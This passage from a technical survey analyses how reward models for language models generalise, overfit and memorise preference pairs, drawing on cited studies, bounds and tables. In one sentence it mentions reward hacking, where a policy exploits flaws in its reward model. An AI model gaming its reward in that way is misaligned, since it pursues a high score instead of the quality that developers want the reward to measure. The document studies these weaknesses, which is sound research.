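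Its rate of convergence is too slow to explain why reward models work. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of entries in the embedding, β measures how smooth the utility is, and α measures how rare the lopsided comparisons are. With α = 1, β = 2 and an embedding of 10 entries, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons. With 4,096 entries it takes 2^1025 times as many, a number with 309 digits. Reward models learn useful scores from tens of thousands of comparisons, so human preferences are presumably much simpler than the theorem allows for, and depend on relatively few directions in the embedding.

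A model that predicts win rates accurately can still get margins wrong. Overestimating the win rate by half a percentage point puts the margin off by 0.02 when the true rate is 50 percent, but by 0.70 when it is 99 percent. Sun and colleagues conclude that labellers should compare responses that are fairly close in utility.

### Getting the order right

Sun and colleagues think most users need only the order of responses, so they propose a less demanding goal called order consistency. A reward model is order-consistent if it puts any two responses in the same order as their true utilities. Any increasing transformation of the true utility meets this standard, however unevenly it changes the gaps between responses.

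Nobody observes the true order, so a developer can only check a model's agreement with fallible labels. Higher agreement still indicates a better order if labellers are right more often than not and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Suppose labellers are right on 75 percent of pairs. A model with the perfect order would agree with 75 percent of labels, and a model with the correct order on 80 percent of pairs would agree with 65 percent (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). Agreement becomes an unreliable guide when labellers make systematic mistakes. If they tend to pick the longer response regardless of merit, a model with the same bias can agree with them more often than the true order does.

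Sun and colleagues assume that labellers are more reliable when the gap in utility is larger, and prove a lower bound on how well a model that fits the labels must match the true order. The bound is weak. Even when a model matches 99.5 percent of the labels, and labellers are right at least 97 percent of the time on nearly all pairs, it guarantees only that the model orders a little under 70 percent of pairs correctly. Labellers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the bound gives no useful figure for data like theirs.

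A reward model doesn't need the Bradley–Terry loss if the goal is only to rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues instead train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response alone, whether it won or lost its comparison. The response's score is its predicted log odds of winning. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and datasets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Existing reward models, which they call "golden", replaced human labellers, and the researchers added noise that made between 5 and 38 percent of the labels wrong. To test each new reward model, they used it to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and measured how much its choices raised the golden score.

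The classifiers generally did better. Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more as the noise increased. In the runs that varied the amount of data, the classifiers did better at every size. A model can therefore learn to rank new responses without being trained to compare them, which suggests that the features matter more than the loss. However, the golden models were built to give every response a single true score, so these runs cannot show whether human preferences have one.

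The runs also showed that reward models learn very little from some pairs. For each prompt, Sun and colleagues took ten responses and kept only the two that the golden model ranked in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the golden score at all. Pairing the best response with the worst worked much better, and so did comparing responses to different prompts, which typically differed more in score. Developers usually collect pairs by drawing two responses at random for one prompt, and these were on average about as close in score as the two in the middle.

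This is compatible with the advice to compare close responses, because the two findings concern different things. The label on a near tie is close to random, so it gives little information about which response is better. If one response is far better, it wins whether the margin is 5 or 10, so the label gives little information about the size of the margin.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues give a more precise account of when a model trained on comparisons orders new pairs correctly. It does so whenever the error in its estimated margin is smaller than the true margin. If the true margin is 2.0, an estimate that is off by 1.5 still has the right sign, but the same error can reverse a pair whose true margin is 0.5. Accuracy therefore depends on how large the true margins are and how well the training data determine them.

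For the second factor they define a quantity called connectivity. Take any two scoring functions, f and g, that the model could learn, and write Δf and Δg for the margins they give to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_test(f − g)

The numerator measures how much f and g disagree about the training comparisons. The denominator measures how much their difference varies among test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is low when two functions can agree on almost every training comparison and still rank the test responses differently. The training data then give no reason to prefer one function to the other.

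Suppose that in every training pair the two responses differ in politeness but contain the same number of factual errors. Adding a penalty for errors to the reward function would not change its margin on any of these pairs. The training pairs therefore have zero connectivity to a test set in which responses differ in accuracy, and more pairs of the same kind will not raise it. When each item has its own score, zero connectivity means that the items fall into groups that nobody has compared with each other, which is one way to violate Ford's condition.

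Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the margins on test pairs is at most a constant times

(1 / connectivity) × (complexity + a term that shrinks as 1/√n)

The complexity term measures how well the available scoring functions can fit random labels, and therefore their capacity to memorise. For a linear head on fixed features, it is small once there are many more comparisons than features. A network with billions of weights can fit random labels very well, so the bound guarantees little for a reward model whose weights are all trained. The proof also assumes that the true scores are bounded and that the model can represent them.

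The researchers tested the theory on synthetic data with 16 items and known scores. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. When they spaced the true scores evenly and kept the same order, networks learned the order from far fewer comparisons, and the gain was largest on the pairs whose scores had been closest. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

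They then took 10,000 real preference pairs from each of four datasets and trained a separate linear head for each dataset on frozen hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP's preferences are inferred from votes on Reddit comments, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four heads on the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, labelled by a strong existing reward model.

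| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 percent |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 percent |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 percent |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 percent |

Pukdee and colleagues read the table as support for both factors. SHP has the highest connectivity but small margins, the two safety datasets have large margins but low connectivity, and UltraFeedback does well on both. Four datasets are too few to establish this, since two factors can explain almost any four results. Accuracy is also about the same on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, although PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity. The table reports the margins the heads learned, while the theory concerns the true margins.

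The accuracies are better evidence. All four heads did much better than chance, including three trained on other kinds of text labelled in other ways. Training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points, so most of what each head learned about preference carried over. In any case, a head with 4,096 weights could not have fitted 10,000 arbitrary labels.

### New prompts and new language models

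A test pair can be new in several ways. The prompt may be new, or the responses may come from a language model that contributed nothing to the training data. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, separated the two. They used the prompts in UltraFeedback, each of which comes with four responses from a pool of 17 language models. For 51,200 of the prompts they took two of the four responses as a training pair, and a stronger reward model called ArmoRM supplied the labels. They fine-tuned whole language models on these pairs and evaluated them on four test sets:

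- the two unused responses to each training prompt
- responses from the same 17 language models to new prompts
- responses from four other language models to the training prompts
- responses from those four language models to new prompts

Every test response was new to the reward model, even in the first set. The researchers scored that set by pairwise accuracy and the other three, which have four responses to each prompt, by Kendall's τ. This rank correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B, τ was 0.705 on new prompts and fell to 0.587 when the language models were new as well.

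Those two figures alone could suggest that the new prompts and the new language models each lowered performance somewhat. Converting τ to pairwise accuracy, which is (1 + τ)/2 when there are no ties, lets us compare all four sets.

| Reward model built on | Both familiar | New prompts | New language models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81 percent | 81 percent | 76 percent | 75 percent |
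| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84 percent | 84 percent | 78 percent | 78 percent |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85 percent | 84 percent | 81 percent | 80 percent |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85 percent | 85 percent | 80 percent | 79 percent |

Training on one pair of responses to a prompt did not noticeably help the reward models judge two other responses to it. Nearly all the drop in accuracy, about 4 to 6 percentage points, came from judging responses written by new language models, and it was about the same whether or not the prompts were familiar.

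One possible reason is that the reward models had partly learned to recognise which language model wrote a response. The original 17 language models ranged from the weak Pythia 12B to GPT-4, so a reward model that recognised each one's style and associated it with a rough level of quality could order many pairs without using the content of the responses. This would work equally well on new prompts but fail on new language models, which is the pattern in the table. Hong and colleagues point instead to growth in the size of the hidden states during training, which may be a symptom of the same dependence on who wrote the response.

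The new pairs may also have been harder to rank. The four new language models were all small and instruction-tuned, with between 1.7 and about 7 billion weights, so their responses were probably closer in quality than those of Pythia and GPT-4. Smaller differences in quality lower accuracy even if the reward model scores responses as well as before. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but a comparison restricted to pairs with equal differences in ArmoRM score would help.

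Reinforcement learning changes a policy and therefore its responses, and developers have long relied on reward models to cope with this change. Yet research on the problem has mostly tested reward models on data much like their training data. A policy can also exploit flaws in its reward model, which is called reward hacking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that leading methods for preventing reward hacking struggle when the test data differ from the training data.

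Reward models can also predict the choices of labellers who contributed no training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by dividing their labellers into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the new labellers' choices 69.6 percent of the time, against 72.4 percent for labellers who had contributed to the training data. This small gap suggests that little of what the models learned was peculiar to individual labellers. But all the labellers had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the scores would match the preferences of the wider public.

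### Fresh prompts from real users

A benchmark can overstate generalisation if its prompts have circulated for years, since developers may have trained their models on them or on close copies. To avoid this, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70 percent of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* from unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots, and checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models. For most prompts, the reward model succeeds only if it scores the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

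Picking the correct response out of four is harder than judging pairs. A model that scores the correct response above any particular wrong one 90 percent of the time might pick it out of four as little as 70 percent of the time, if its mistakes on the three wrong responses fall on different questions. When the benchmark appeared, leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion weights, averaged 84.1 percent on the new benchmark.

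| Domain | What the reward model must do | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Prefer a response that addresses the question | 98.4 |
| Safety | Prefer the right choice between helping and refusing | 96.7 |
| Factuality | Prefer a response without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Ties | Prefer every correct answer to every wrong one | 81.2 |
| Mathematics | Prefer a correct solution | 77.6 |
| Precise instructions | Prefer a response that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |

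These scores are far above chance on questions the reward model is unlikely to have seen, which is strong evidence against pure memorisation. The reward model was nearly perfect at detecting off-topic responses, but it was wrong on a third of the questions that depended on a simple, checkable rule. If its score measured one general quality, some things that plainly matter counted for little in it.

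The Ties domain tests slightly more than order. A typical question asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A reward model has to score all the correct answers above all the wrong ones, and it has to leave a wider gap between the two groups than among the correct answers. A model that scored "red" at 5, "green" at 1 and "brown" at 0 would get the order right but fail on spacing, because the two correct answers are 4 points apart while "green" is only 1 point above "brown". The domain tests spacing only through this rough comparison of gaps, and only for short answers.

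Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models. On mathematics, those built on Qwen 2.5 7B did better than those built on Llama models ten times as large, and Qwen models are themselves strong at mathematics. One collection of preference pairs helped more with safety and focus, another with factuality, and combining them gave the best average. It seems that many of the features a reward model uses to score new responses were already in the language model it started from, and that the comparisons mainly teach it which of those features to reward.

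Eight of the eighteen best of these reward models were trained for two passes over their data. Developers have often avoided a second pass because it gives a network more opportunity to memorise, but these eight models still had good accuracy on new prompts.

Scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues had trained. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. This kind of overfitting can happen even if a model never saw the test pairs, because a developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores best is fitting it to the test indirectly. Accuracy on the new benchmark does predict how well a reward model chooses among finished answers, but it is less reliable for predicting how well the model works in reinforcement learning.

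### What accuracy on unseen pairs can establish

Reward models do far better than chance with new prompts, new language models and new labellers, so pure memorisation can't explain their performance.

It is harder to say how far their accuracy extends, because any fixed test set samples only a small part of what people might ask. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose looking for failures directly, by searching a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the pairs of responses on which two reward models disagree most. A trusted judge then decides which model is right. At least one model must be wrong about each pair, so even a few judgments are informative. The method uses these judgments to compute a Bradley–Terry ranking of the reward models, as Chatbot Arena does for its few competitors and many contests.

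A reward model can pick the same best response under every wording of a prompt and still change the order of the others, so its accuracy at picking the best response doesn't show whether its full ranking is stable. *RMGAP* (2026) evaluates 24 reward model configurations and measures, among other things, whether a model's ranking of the responses stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased.

A reward model can have high accuracy even if its scores are badly spaced. Cubing scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 gives 8.0, 1.0 and −0.125, which preserves the order. But the gap between the first two responses grows from 1.0 to 7.0, while the gap between the last two shrinks from 1.5 to 1.125. A model can also achieve high accuracy by relying on a shortcut such as length, provided the shortcut works on the test pairs too.

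Accuracy on new pairs also does not show how much a model has memorised. Suppose labellers mislabel a random quarter of pairs. One reward model learns the correct rule and ignores the wrong labels. Another learns the same rule but also memorises every wrong label in its training data as an exception. If these exceptions do not affect its scores for other responses, both models agree with 75 percent of the labels on new pairs. On the training pairs, the first agrees with 75 percent and the second with 100 percent.

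## How overfitting appears, and which pairs are memorised

The usual way to check for memorisation is to compare a reward model's performance on its training pairs with its performance on held-out pairs as training continues. At first both improve. Overfitting begins when performance keeps improving on the training pairs but stalls or gets worse on the held-out pairs. Reward models often reach this point after one epoch, a single pass over the data.

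### One pass or several

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled together all the pairs from their rankings, their reward model overfitted within the first pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the pairs trained the model on each response eight times, with a separate weight update each time.

They solved this by processing the nine responses once, computing all 36 margins from the nine scores, and adjusting the weights once for the whole group. The labels were the same, but the network now trained on each response in one update instead of eight. Accuracy and loss on held-out pairs both improved, and training needed much less computation. Lambert gives another reason to average the loss over each prompt's pairs. Without averaging, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because nine responses make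 36 pairs and four make only six.

One epoch is still a common choice even where each response appears only once. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley–Terry models for one epoch because such models "are known to overfit beyond 1 epoch", but trains its generative reward models, which give their verdicts as text, for three epochs. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova trained reward models on two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. Held-out accuracy was highest after one epoch on both datasets, and after three epochs it had fallen from 65 to 63 percent on one and from 72 to 69 percent on the other.

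These are small losses, and one epoch is not always best: several of the best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had two.

The training loss changes much more than the held-out accuracy. In the runs by Verhoeven and colleagues, the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch. During the first epoch, every pair is new to the network, so the training loss measures performance on unseen data. When the second epoch begins, the loss falls at once because the network's weights have already been adjusted to the labels of those pairs. The size of each drop roughly measures how much the network retained about individual pairs. The researchers continued five runs for ten epochs, and the drops recurred until the network had memorised essentially all its training pairs.

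### When loss gets worse and accuracy does not

Held-out loss and held-out accuracy can give different impressions of the same training run, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while loss also depends on the margin's size.

Suppose a reward model orders 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, and every margin is either 1 or −1. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training triples every margin, the model still orders 70 pairs correctly, but its average loss rises to 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every response the same score. The loss on each correct pair falls only slightly because it was already low, while the loss on each wrong pair rises from 1.31 to about 3.05.

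A rising held-out loss can therefore mean that the model's ordering has become worse, that its margins have become too large (overconfidence), or both. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reports loss and accuracy on two datasets. On HH-RLHF, accuracy fell as the loss got worse. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, accuracy did not drop significantly, but the loss also changed little. The two effects seem to occur together, and a developer cannot separate them by tracking only loss or only accuracy.

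### How one rare comparison distorts the scores

Zhu and colleagues trace overfitting to comparisons that are rare in the data. In their example, options A, B and C have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once, and C has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, the model can always fit the result better by raising C's score further above A's, so nothing in the data limits the gap. As training continues, the gap grows and the model gets worse at predicting new comparisons between A and C. It also ranks C as the best of the three.

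A short training run avoids this. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent gives each option a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. A beats B about 731 times, loses to B about 269 times and loses to C once, so its wins minus losses come to 461. The figure is −462 for B and 1 for C. A is far ahead after this step because each score reflects the amount of evidence for that option. With further training, the gap between A and B settles near its correct value of 1, while C's score keeps rising because of a single label.

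Nearly every response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison, as C does. But a reward model shares its weights across responses, so the example applies better to features of the text than to whole responses. A feature that appears in thousands of pairs gets a reliable weight, just as the gap between A and B is estimated reliably. A rare feature that appears in one winning response can get a large weight by chance, and that weight grows with every epoch.

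Zhu and colleagues propose replacing every label after each epoch with a weighted average of the old label and the model's predicted probability. In their language-model experiments, the prediction had a weight of 0.7. If the label is 1 and the model predicts 0.6, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the next epoch pushes the margin towards a finite value. Labels that agree with many other pairs stay near 1 because the model quickly learns to predict them, while isolated labels drift towards 0.5.

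Zhu and colleagues tested the method on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights, using labels generated by a larger reward model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the held-out loss with smoothed labels kept falling. However, they also prove that if the method ran until nothing changed, every label would become 0.5 and all the scores would be equal. It works before then because the scores of well-supported pairs move much faster than their labels, so developers still have to choose when to stop. A variant that does converge to the true scores performed worse in preliminary experiments and overfitted.

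### How margins grow inside the network

Hong and colleagues looked for the part of the network that produces ever larger margins. A reward model's score is the product of its linear head and the hidden state, which can be written as

r(x, y) = ‖w‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ

where w is the list of weights in the head, h(x, y) is the hidden state, the double bars give the length of a vector (its norm), and ψ is the angle between the two vectors. The margin has the same form:

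margin = ‖w‖ · ‖h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)‖ · cos ψ_Δ

where ψ_Δ is the angle between the head and the difference of the two hidden states.

Training could enlarge the margin by lengthening the head, moving the two hidden states further apart, or aligning their difference with the head. Hong and colleagues found that the head's length stayed close to 1, its expected value before training. The distance between the hidden states grew steadily. It also varied more between pairs as training went on, and a minority of pairs ended up very far apart.

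Suppose the head has length 1, the hidden states of two responses are 2 apart, and the cosine is 0.5. The margin is then 1. If the distance grows to 6 while the angle stays the same, the margin rises to 3, even though the network has learned nothing new about which response is better. Margins can therefore triple while accuracy stays at 70 percent.

Hidden states with a large norm (length) cause more problems on unfamiliar text. In ordinary reward models, the range of norms differed between familiar and new data, so a new response's score depended partly on the norm of its hidden state. Hong and colleagues tested this explanation by training with other losses. A loss that pushed margins up harder gave consistently lower accuracy than the ordinary one. A loss that stopped pushing once a margin reached a set value sometimes did better on responses from new language models. But dividing out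 the size of the scores made performance worse in every test, so the norms seem to carry some useful information.

Their own remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (mean of all scores in the batch)²

A batch is the group of pairs that the network processes before each weight update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues call the penalty batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation because it is lowest when the scores in a batch add up to zero.

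The penalty depends on the mean score of a batch, although the paper describes it as pulling on each response in proportion to that response's own score. Scores of 10 and −10 have a mean of zero and incur no penalty, so the penalty does not limit margins directly. It discourages batches in which most scores are high or most are low. Over random batches, its expected value is the squared mean of all scores plus the variance of the pairs' average scores divided by the number of pairs in a batch. It therefore mainly limits how much the average score varies between pairs, including variation from the prompt offsets that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free. Whatever the mechanism, hidden-state norms varied much less with the penalty, and the penalised models agreed best with ArmoRM, the stronger reward model that supplied the labels, on both new prompts and new language models.

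Hong and colleagues also measured how many directions the hidden states occupy. The measure, called effective rank, is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total spread, computed from the singular values of the hidden states. If the hidden states spread equally along 20 directions, the effective rank is 20. If nearly all the spread lies along one direction, it is close to 1.

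| Reward model | Effective rank on training data | Effective rank on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 23.3 | 33.8 |
| With sum-to-zero penalty | 33.5 | 33.6 |

The two models' hidden states occupy almost the same number of directions on new data, but on the training data the ordinary model's occupy about ten fewer. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordinary model has overfitted, simplifying its representation of the training pairs in a way that does not carry over to other text. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the ordinary model was a checkpoint released by other developers and may differ from the other model in more than the penalty.

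The penalty had mixed effects on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can detect small differences in content without being misled by style. RM-Bench counts a case as easy when the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal when the two styles match, and hard when the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

| Strength of penalty (λ) | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
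|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Accuracy on hard cases rose by about 8 percentage points, accuracy on easy cases fell by 6.5, and overall accuracy did not change. A model that relies less on style would show this pattern, because style favours the right answer in easy cases and the wrong one in hard cases. Accuracy on normal cases, where style gives no help, fell slightly. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced the model's reliance on style without improving its judgment of content. That is still useful if the model will score responses whose style has been optimised for high scores.

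*reWordBench* (2025) trains reward models to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase, in order to reduce overfitting to wording. Models trained this way lost less accuracy when the researchers altered the benchmark inputs, including in ways quite unlike paraphrasing. The safety questions were an exception, probably because the training data had no safety examples.

### Measuring memorisation pair by pair

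Verhoeven and colleagues identified the pairs that a reward model had memorised by estimating how much training on each pair raised the probability of its correct label, a measure called counterfactual memorisation. Training curves and effective rank cannot identify these pairs because they describe a whole dataset.

The researchers drew 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each subset, because training a separate model without each pair would have required tens of thousands of models. Every pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. For each pair, they averaged the probability of the correct label over the 20 models trained on it (the training probability) and over the other 5 (the held-out probability). The pair's memorisation score is the difference between these two averages.

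They used two datasets:

- PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries. At the start of a conversation, each person saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models and rated them from 1 to 100.
- Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs in the English-language part that the researchers used, from about 770 people in India and the United States. One language model wrote all the responses, and people picked the best of four.

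The reward models started from Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. To save computation, the researchers trained only 22.5 million added weights, which is still almost 400 for each pair in PRISM. One epoch gave the best held-out accuracy, but they trained for three to observe memorisation. They therefore found more of it than a developer who stopped after one epoch would.

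Most pairs had a high probability of the correct label in both conditions, so the models could predict their labels almost as well from other people's pairs. Very high memorisation scores were rare. The reward models had learned general rules that covered most of the data, but they still put about a third of held-out pairs in the wrong order. Held-out accuracy was 63 percent on PRISM and 69 percent on Community Alignment.

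Verhoeven and colleagues left out whole users, so that a model could not learn a person's tastes from some of that person's pairs and apply them to the others. A pair's memorisation score therefore includes what the model learned from the user's other pairs as well as from the pair itself. PRISM has about 41 pairs per user and Community Alignment about 178. The researchers checked whether differences between users explained the scores and found that memorisation varied far more among one user's pairs than between users.

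They also acknowledge that five models are few for estimating a held-out probability. If a pair's probability varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of five would have a standard error of about 0.09. An error that large can hide small differences between individual pairs, but patterns across thousands of pairs remain visible.

To see whether the results depended on model size, the researchers repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a model of 3 billion weights, using eight training runs with each pair and two without it. The memorisation scores were slightly higher than the smaller model's but strongly correlated with them, and the same features predicted both. The researchers note that the results are little evidence about reward models with more than 10 billion weights. Training all of a model's weights would probably also increase memorisation, since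 earlier research found that training only a small set of added weights reduces it.

### What the memorised pairs have in common

Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by how its two responses differed in features such as length, politeness, emotion and whether the response refused the request. They also included what the datasets recorded about the users and the language models. They trained a small network to predict the training probability, the held-out probability and the memorisation score from these features. The features explained 39 percent of the variation in memorisation scores on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment.

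The table below gives the average size of each feature's contribution to those predictions. The researchers computed these averages from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features used to make it.

| Dataset | Feature | Training probability | Held-out probability | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which language models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM | Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
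| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Community Alignment | Strength of preference | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Community Alignment | Characteristics of the user | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community Alignment | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

On PRISM, a user who rates two responses 95 and 10 has a much stronger preference than one who rates them 55 and 50. The training probability rose steeply with the strength of the preference, while the held-out probability barely changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they think a reward model should learn general rules for obvious cases and memorise subtle or controversial ones. The models instead memorised the obvious cases, where training can keep enlarging the margin and lowering the loss with little risk of being wrong.

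The training method may have produced some of this pattern in PRISM, because the loss included the strength of each preference. Llama 2's developers had found that this technique helped on clear-cut pairs and hurt on similar ones. The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term. But there the researchers could estimate the strength of a preference only for prompts that several users had seen, and repetition may itself make a pair easier to memorise.

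PRISM's pairs share responses, which could also contribute. Suppose a user rates four responses 90, 60, 50 and 10, which makes six pairs. The top response wins three comparisons, the second wins two, the third wins one and the bottom wins none. If the scores start equal, one step of training on these pairs makes them proportional to 3, 1, −1 and −3, according to the result of Zhu and colleagues. The margin between the top and bottom responses is therefore three times the margin between the middle two, even if the network has learned only these six labels.

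These pairs also may not have been easy for the reward model, even though they were easy for the users, who had strong preferences. Models that had not trained on the pairs did little better on them than on others, so the models had mostly not learned to detect whatever made the users so sure.

**Artefacts of the dataset.** On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models did not receive this information, but each language model has a recognisable style. The reward models gave consistently higher scores to some language models than to others, in nearly the same order as the users did. When a user preferred the response from the generally weaker language model, the held-out probability of the correct label fell sharply, while the training probability fell only moderately. The reward models had learned which language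 models usually write better responses, and had memorised many of the exceptions.

This supports the hypothesis that Hong and colleagues' reward models did worse on responses from new language models because they had partly learned to recognise which model wrote a response.

Community Alignment has only one author, and the characteristics of its users mattered more. Held-out predictions were much worse for people who had at most completed secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics, but nearly all its members had joined in a second round of recruitment intended to include more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the models memorised an artefact of how the dataset was collected. This group, about 14 percent of users, may instead have somewhat different preferences, which a rule learned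 mainly from the other users does not fit. In that case, the problem would mainly be that the models fail to represent a minority, and removing the group from the data would make it worse.

**Exceptions to shortcuts.** Length and complexity influenced the held-out probability about twice as much as the training probability. Models predicted the label well without having trained on the pair when the preferred response was the longer one, but tended to get it wrong when the preferred response was shorter, unless they had trained on that pair. Similarly, they generalised easily to pairs in which the user preferred compliance, but had to memorise those in which the user preferred a refusal.

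The researchers found similar patterns without choosing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each pair with a few features it learns from the data, and used a language model to describe those features. On PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs had brief preferred responses, sometimes only a single word. Pairs that the models predicted well in both conditions had long, neutral preferred responses that did everything the user asked. Pairs with middling probabilities in both conditions often concerned political controversies, where users with different views would choose differently. The researchers found much less of a pattern in Community Alignment, where one language model wrote all the responses, which differed less.

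Many of these exceptions are probably labelled correctly. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" may well be a better answer than three paragraphs about the city. A reward model that memorises this pair will rank it correctly from then on, but it hasn't learned that simple questions call for short answers, so it will still score the longer response higher on the next such question. Memorising such pairs therefore hides the length rule's failures on the training data.

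Verhoeven and colleagues point out that all these results are associations. Longer responses differ from shorter ones in many other ways, so the regression cannot show that length itself caused a score. Showing that would require changing the length while keeping everything else the same, or intervening on the network's internal representations.

### A general rule that is the wrong rule

A preference for long responses is a general rule that is often correct, rather than memorisation or a measure of quality. The rule works as well on held-out pairs from the same source as on the training pairs, so the training curves show no sign of overfitting. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would only make the estimate of the rule more precise.

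Because the rule is general, however, someone who knows what it is can measure it and subtract it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, do this for length without retraining the reward model. ("Calibration" in their title means removing a bias, not matching probabilities to frequencies.) They assume that each score is the sum of two parts:

score = corrected score + b(length)

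where b is a smooth curve. To estimate the curve, they take a collection of scored responses and compute the typical score at each length, using a regression that gives more weight to responses of similar length. They then subtract the curve from every score.

Suppose a response of 2,000 characters scores 3.0 and a response of 500 characters to the same prompt scores 2.4, a margin of 0.6 in favour of the longer one. If responses of about 2,000 characters typically score 2.5 and those of about 500 typically score 1.2, length alone accounts for a difference of 1.3. The corrected margin is 0.6 − 1.3 = −0.7, so the shorter response now wins. It scores 1.2 above what is typical for its length, while the longer one scores only 0.5 above.

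Huang and colleagues applied the correction to 33 reward models and tested them on RewardBench. The best version raised the average score by 3.11 points, though a few models lost up to about one point. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A similar correction for headings, lists and bold text raised the average score by 1.86 points, so formatting seems to be a weaker shortcut than length, or at least one that lowers scores less on this benchmark.

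Deducting 0.001 points per character is a simpler method and gained 2.18 points on average, but it was less reliable. When the researchers ranked chatbots with reward models, the deduction worsened one reward model's ranking and had no effect on another's. Reward models differ in how widely their scores are spread, so the same deduction can be large for one model and trivial for another. The regression avoids this because it estimates the effect of length in each model's own units.

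The correction depends on the strong assumption that true quality is unrelated to length on average. If longer answers in the collection really are better, perhaps because they cover more of the question, subtracting the curve removes some of that quality along with the bias. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the curve, but how large that part should be cannot be determined from the scores. Someone has to decide, or collect human judgments of responses matched for length.

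A few hundred scored responses are enough to estimate the curve, because all responses share it. The method can't correct for memorised exceptions, because they have no common curve to subtract. It also works only for features that somebody has thought to measure, and "written in the style of a strong language model" is much harder to measure than length.

The curve also combines responses to different prompts. If programming questions tend to get long answers and also have high prompt offsets, the regression will attribute the offset to length. It will then penalise long answers to every other kind of question for a difference unrelated to length.

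## Pairwise accuracy and calibrated win probabilities

Subtracting a length curve from a reward model's scores can change which of two responses wins. Dividing every score by the same positive number keeps the same winner, and therefore the same accuracy, but can greatly change the win probabilities that the scores imply.

### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

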